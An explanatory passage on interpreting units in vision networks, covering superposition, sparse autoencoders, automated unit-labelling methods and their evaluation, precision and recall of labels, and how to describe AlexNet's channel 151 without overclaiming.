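Directions in a real layer can overlap much less than in the example, where the cosine between "face" and "flower" is 0.71 (0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction). Two random directions in the space of conv5's 256 channels would typically have a cosine of about 0.06. With so little overlap, a layer can hold many more features than it has units, although the features interfere with each other somewhat.

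Mixed units alone don't prove superposition, a distinction made in the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Suppose a layer has two units and represents only two features, with a face producing activations (10, 5) and a car (5, 10). Both units respond to both objects, so each looks polysemantic. But $2u_1-u_2$ gives 15 for a face, 0 for a car and 15 for a picture with both, so the two features don't interfere with each other. The layer has enough units for its features, but spreads each feature across both units.

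### When one name doesn't fit

The simplest solution is to list the triggers, as in "cat faces, cat legs or the fronts of cars". The list should include how strongly the unit responds to each and what share of its active images each accounts for. But researchers can always add another trigger to explain a picture that doesn't fit, until the list describes the sample instead of the unit. A trigger therefore belongs on the list only if new pictures of it also activate the unit.

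One can also sort the unit's top images into clusters and name each cluster. This is easy to automate, but it can't find a trigger that is missing from the top images, as flowers were for channel 2. The clusters also depend on the features used to describe the images. If those features come from another network, the clustering might separate men's faces from women's even if the unit responds equally to both. Some methods choose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. The score is undefined for a single cluster, so these methods need an extra rule to identify a unit with only one trigger.

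A more radical option is to interpret directions, which are weighted combinations of channels, instead of single channels. In the example, the direction $u_1-u_2$ responds to faces alone, though neither unit does. The right directions are hard to find. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single channels do, and that it was almost entirely unclear how to select meaningful ones.

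A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to learn the directions from data. It takes a layer's activations $\mathbf a$ and computes a long list of feature activations $f_i$, from which it has to rebuild $\mathbf a$:

$$f_i = \max(0,\;\mathbf w_i\cdot\mathbf a + b_i),\qquad \hat{\mathbf a} = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf d_i$$

Each $\mathbf d_i$ is the direction of one feature in the layer. Training reduces the error $\lVert\mathbf a-\hat{\mathbf a}\rVert^2$ while keeping most of the $f_i$ at zero, either with a penalty on their sum or by allowing only a fixed number to be active. Researchers hope that limiting each picture to a few active features will make those features correspond to separate things in the picture.

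An autoencoder can also get this wrong, even with the right features. Suppose it has learned the three correct directions from the example, each with length 1. It can rebuild the activations (10, 10) exactly with coefficients of 10 on "face" and 10 on "car", or with 14.1 on "flower". A penalty on the sum of the coefficients favours "flower" because 14.1 is less than 20, so the autoencoder can activate "flower" for a picture of a face and a car.

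### A pilot with 100 neurons and 100 features

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in a convolutional network from the DINOv3 family. They trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder on one middle layer with 768 channels, allowing 64 features to be active at a time. They then generated four images for each of 100 randomly chosen neurons and 100 randomly chosen features.

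Their generator is a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic picture step by step. They steer it so that it produces an image $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is how likely the image is without steering, $s(x)$ is the activation of the neuron or feature, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the activation counts. The aim is to get images that activate the unit and still look natural.

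The language model GPT-5.4 rated how clearly the images in each set of four shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. Neurons averaged 2.24 and features 2.90. A rating above 2.5 counted as a success, and 28% of the neurons and 74% of the features met that threshold. The gap of 46 percentage points is far too large to be explained by which 100 neurons and 100 features were sampled.

The meaning of the gap is less certain. Only one rater, a language model, judged the images. In the paper's main study, which compared ways of generating images, four people used the same scale to rate images that this generator made for 100 features, and their average ratings ranged from 2.31 to 3.57. That range is about twice as wide as the difference between neurons and features. A strict or lenient rater can still compare neurons and features fairly, but a human rater might see a different gap. The pilot also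 covers only one layer of one network, and no rater checked whether the shared concept predicts the activation on real photographs.

The results also depend on the generator. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, the quality scores of the images fell. They advise interpreting the generated images relative to the chosen generator. A generator that can produce little except faces would be an especially bad choice for studying a suspected face unit.

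A feature with clearer images needs the same tests as a channel, because it can still respond to skin instead of faces, miss most faces, or have no effect on the output. One of the study's features shows that the right name can also depend on the activation level. Images that activated it weakly showed green courts and painted lines, while those that activated it strongly always contained a tennis ball. The name "tennis ball" would fit its top images but leave out much of what it responds to. An autoencoder also leaves part of the layer undescribed. In this study, training stopped when the features explained 85% of the variation in the layer's activations, so no feature shows what the network does with the remaining 15%.

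### How programs label units

Naming thousands of channels or features by hand would take far too long, so researchers have automated the work. Network Dissection, the early method of Bau and colleagues, compares activation maps with areas that people have outlined and labelled. CLIP-Dissect replaced the outlines with CLIP, which can compare any picture with any phrase. In a simple version, a program takes the set $C$ of images that activate the unit most and gives each phrase $t$ from a list the score

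$$g(t) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\cos\big(E_I(x),\,E_T(t)\big)$$

where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are the lists of numbers with which CLIP describes the image and the phrase. The phrase with the highest score becomes the label. If "face" isn't on the list, no channel can get that label, however well it would fit.

Later methods generate their own descriptions. MILAN trains a captioning model, and Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) has a language model summarise captions of the image regions that activate a unit most. MAIA gives a language model tools for running experiments, so that it can propose a description, test it on generated or edited images, and revise it.

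Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, add a test to the approach that uses a fixed list. Their method has three steps:

1. *Select.* Skip any unit whose 99th-percentile activation is less than ten times its median, since it has no clear preference. For the others, keep the 20 images with the highest activation.
2. *Hypothesise.* Crop each image to the region that activates the unit most, cluster the crops, and let CLIP pick the two best phrases for each cluster.
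3. *Verify.* Have an image generator draw each phrase, and count how many of the drawings activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the images in the dataset do. This share is the activation rate.

For one unit in a ResNet-18, the second step produced the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26% for drawings of beards and 98% for drawings of curly coats, so the test showed that the beard label was wrong, although it had looked plausible from the top images.

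Ji and colleagues tested their method on the next-to-last layer of three networks: a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of places. In the ResNet-50, their method's average activation rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect with the same list of phrases. In the ResNet-18, the rates were 84.4% and 56.9%.

Part of this lead comes from how the method computes the average. It drops every phrase whose activation rate is below the average, then averages the rest. If three phrases have rates of 30%, 80% and 100%, dropping the worst one raises the average from 70% to 90% without improving any label. Without the verification step, the ResNet-50 figure was 72.9%, which is a fairer comparison with 57.9%. Even that version skips units without a clear preference, which are probably the hardest to label. Refusing to label a unit is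 often right, but a fair report would also give the share of units left unlabeled.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) revises the labels instead of only filtering them. The program starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that suit the unit and five chosen at random. In each round, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the names with their scores and proposes a new one. An image generator then draws the new label five times, and the label's score is the unit's average activation on those images. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more general label based on the best three, and the program selects the label with the highest score. For one unit, the program started from labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting".

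The evaluation compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect on 100 units in each of six networks: two ResNet-18s, two ResNet-50s and two vision transformers, one of them from the DINOv3 family. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a drawing of the label activates the unit more than a control image does. It averaged 0.95 for LINE and 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. On average, the winning label came from the language model for 25% of the units and was one of the initial class names for the rest.

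The benchmark and LINE use the same image generator, which gives LINE an advantage. With a different generator, LINE's scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues also ran a test without generated images, in which they correlated the unit's activation on real photographs with another model's rating of how well each photograph matched the label. LINE had the highest overall correlation at 0.047, ahead of DnD at 0.041 and CLIP-Dissect at 0.024, though DnD did better on both networks trained on places. A correlation of 0.047 accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in activation. Some of the weakness may lie in the model that rates the match, but the result is still a reason not to treat a label with an AUC of 0.95 as a nearly complete description of the unit.

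Channel 151 would be an awkward case for LINE because no ImageNet class is called "face", so the language model would have to infer that label from class names such as "bridegroom". It might well succeed, but LINE failed to make this kind of inference for a feature that responds to graduation gowns, and the paper attributes the failure to the unrelated class names it started from. The paper also warns that LINE may pursue only one of a polysemantic unit's triggers.

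Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to neuroscience in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, using language models to describe 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, an early and a middle stage of the macaque visual system. Pictures generated from the descriptions drove 96.1% of the V4 neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random pictures. These responses come from "digital twins", networks trained to predict each neuron's activity, so the descriptions still need testing on live neurons.

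### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Drawing images that fit a label and measuring the unit's activation tests whether things that fit the label activate the unit, but not whether other things do too. Two invented units show why both questions matter. The test set has 1,000 images that played no part in choosing the label or the threshold: 300 upright human faces, 100 upside-down human faces, 100 faces of lions and other animals, and 500 pictures without a face.

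Unit A responds mainly to upright human faces. It exceeds its threshold on 270 upright human faces, 10 upside-down faces, 5 animal faces and 15 pictures without a face. Unit B responds to faces of any kind. It exceeds its threshold on 270 upright faces, 80 upside-down faces, 90 animal faces and 10 pictures without a face. F1 is a commonly used average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high.

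| Unit and label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "face" (too broad) | 95% | 57% | 0.71 |
| A, "upright human face" | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| B, "human face" (too narrow) | 78% | 88% | 0.82 |
| B, "face" | 98% | 88% | 0.93 |

For unit A, the label "face" has the better precision, and only its low recall shows that it is too broad. For unit B, both labels have practically the same recall, and only the precision of "human face" shows that it is too narrow.

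Testing a label takes two samples. The first contains pictures that fit the label, including unusual ones such as upside-down faces, and the share that activates the unit shows whether the label is too broad. The second contains pictures that activate the unit, and the share that fits the label shows whether it is too narrow. Ordinary photographs include few upside-down faces, so the label "face" could seem accurate for unit A even on a large random sample unless someone deliberately adds unusual cases.

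Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this into two checks on the measures. Both start with a correct label for a unit, with every image marked as fitting the label or not. The missing labels test removes half of the positive marks at random, which makes the label too narrow. The extra labels test adds positive marks at random until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A useful measure should give the damaged label a lower score than the correct one for nearly every unit.

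Of the 18 measures tested on image and language networks, five passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision failed because it never fell when labels were added, and recall failed because it fell for only 46% of the units when labels were removed. (The paper swaps these two names because it treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activation.) Correlation was also best at identifying the right label for units whose meaning was already known, such as the output units for each class.

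Most of the failures come from rare labels. Removing half the labels for a perfect unit's target lowers informedness from 1 to 0.91 if the target appears in 17% of all images, as faces do in ImageNet. If the target appears in only 0.17% of images, as monarch butterflies do, informedness falls to 0.999, a drop almost too small to detect. Even correlation failed when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it on 25 top images and 25 random ones, a common way to save work.

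Real mistakes may not be random. Somebody who calls a dog unit an "animal" unit adds cats and horses, not a random mixture of pictures. The researchers repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories and got nearly the same results. They describe passing as necessary but not sufficient, and none of these measures shows whether the network uses the unit.

Ji and colleagues' activation rate is a form of recall, so it can favour labels that are too narrow. If drawings of "bearded man facing the camera" always activate a unit, that label gets 100%, even if the unit responds just as well to every other face. LINE's score has a similar bias because it ranks labels by the average activation they produce. The general label from its last step is chosen only if it scores higher than the specific ones, and for the weightlifting unit it didn't. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that their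 benchmark's AUC doesn't pass both checks, which is one reason they added the correlation test.

### Three descriptions of channel 151

The published observations of channel 151 support some descriptions much better than others. This one claims too much:

> Channel 151 is a face detector, which the network uses to represent the concept of a face.

The nine top images all show human faces, which supports only the word "face". "Detector" would need counts of misses and false alarms, "uses" would need an ablation or another intervention, and "concept" would need both and much more. Yosinski and colleagues report none of these.

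A more careful description still goes too far in places:

> Channel 151 is selective for the faces of humans and other animals, whatever their size, pose or lighting.

The top images support "humans". "Other animals" is based on one cat and some lions, all from the cat family, so "humans and some cats" would be closer to the evidence. The webcam demonstration supports a response across several sizes, poses and lighting conditions, but "whatever" also covers cases that nobody tried. "Selective" is probably true, but Yosinski and colleagues did not measure the unit's response to comparison images.

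The third description keeps to what Yosinski and colleagues observed:

In the AlexNet-type network of Yosinski and colleagues, conv5 channel 151 responded to the faces of humans, a cat and lions. In a live demonstration, it kept responding as the faces changed in size, pose and lighting. The nine training patches that activated it most all show human faces. It is not yet clear which property of these pictures it responds to, how many faces it misses or what else activates it.

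| Phrase | Published observation |
|---|---|
| "responded to human faces" | the top images and the webcam demonstration |
| "a cat's face and the faces of lions" | a cat in front of the webcam and a photograph of lions |
| "continued to respond … as their size, pose and lighting changed" | the authors' account of the demonstration, which gives no figures |
| "The nine training patches … all show human faces" | the nine top images in the tool |
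| "It is not yet clear" | no control images and no counts of misses or false alarms in the paper |

In this version, "face" describes what the pictures show, not what in them activates the channel.
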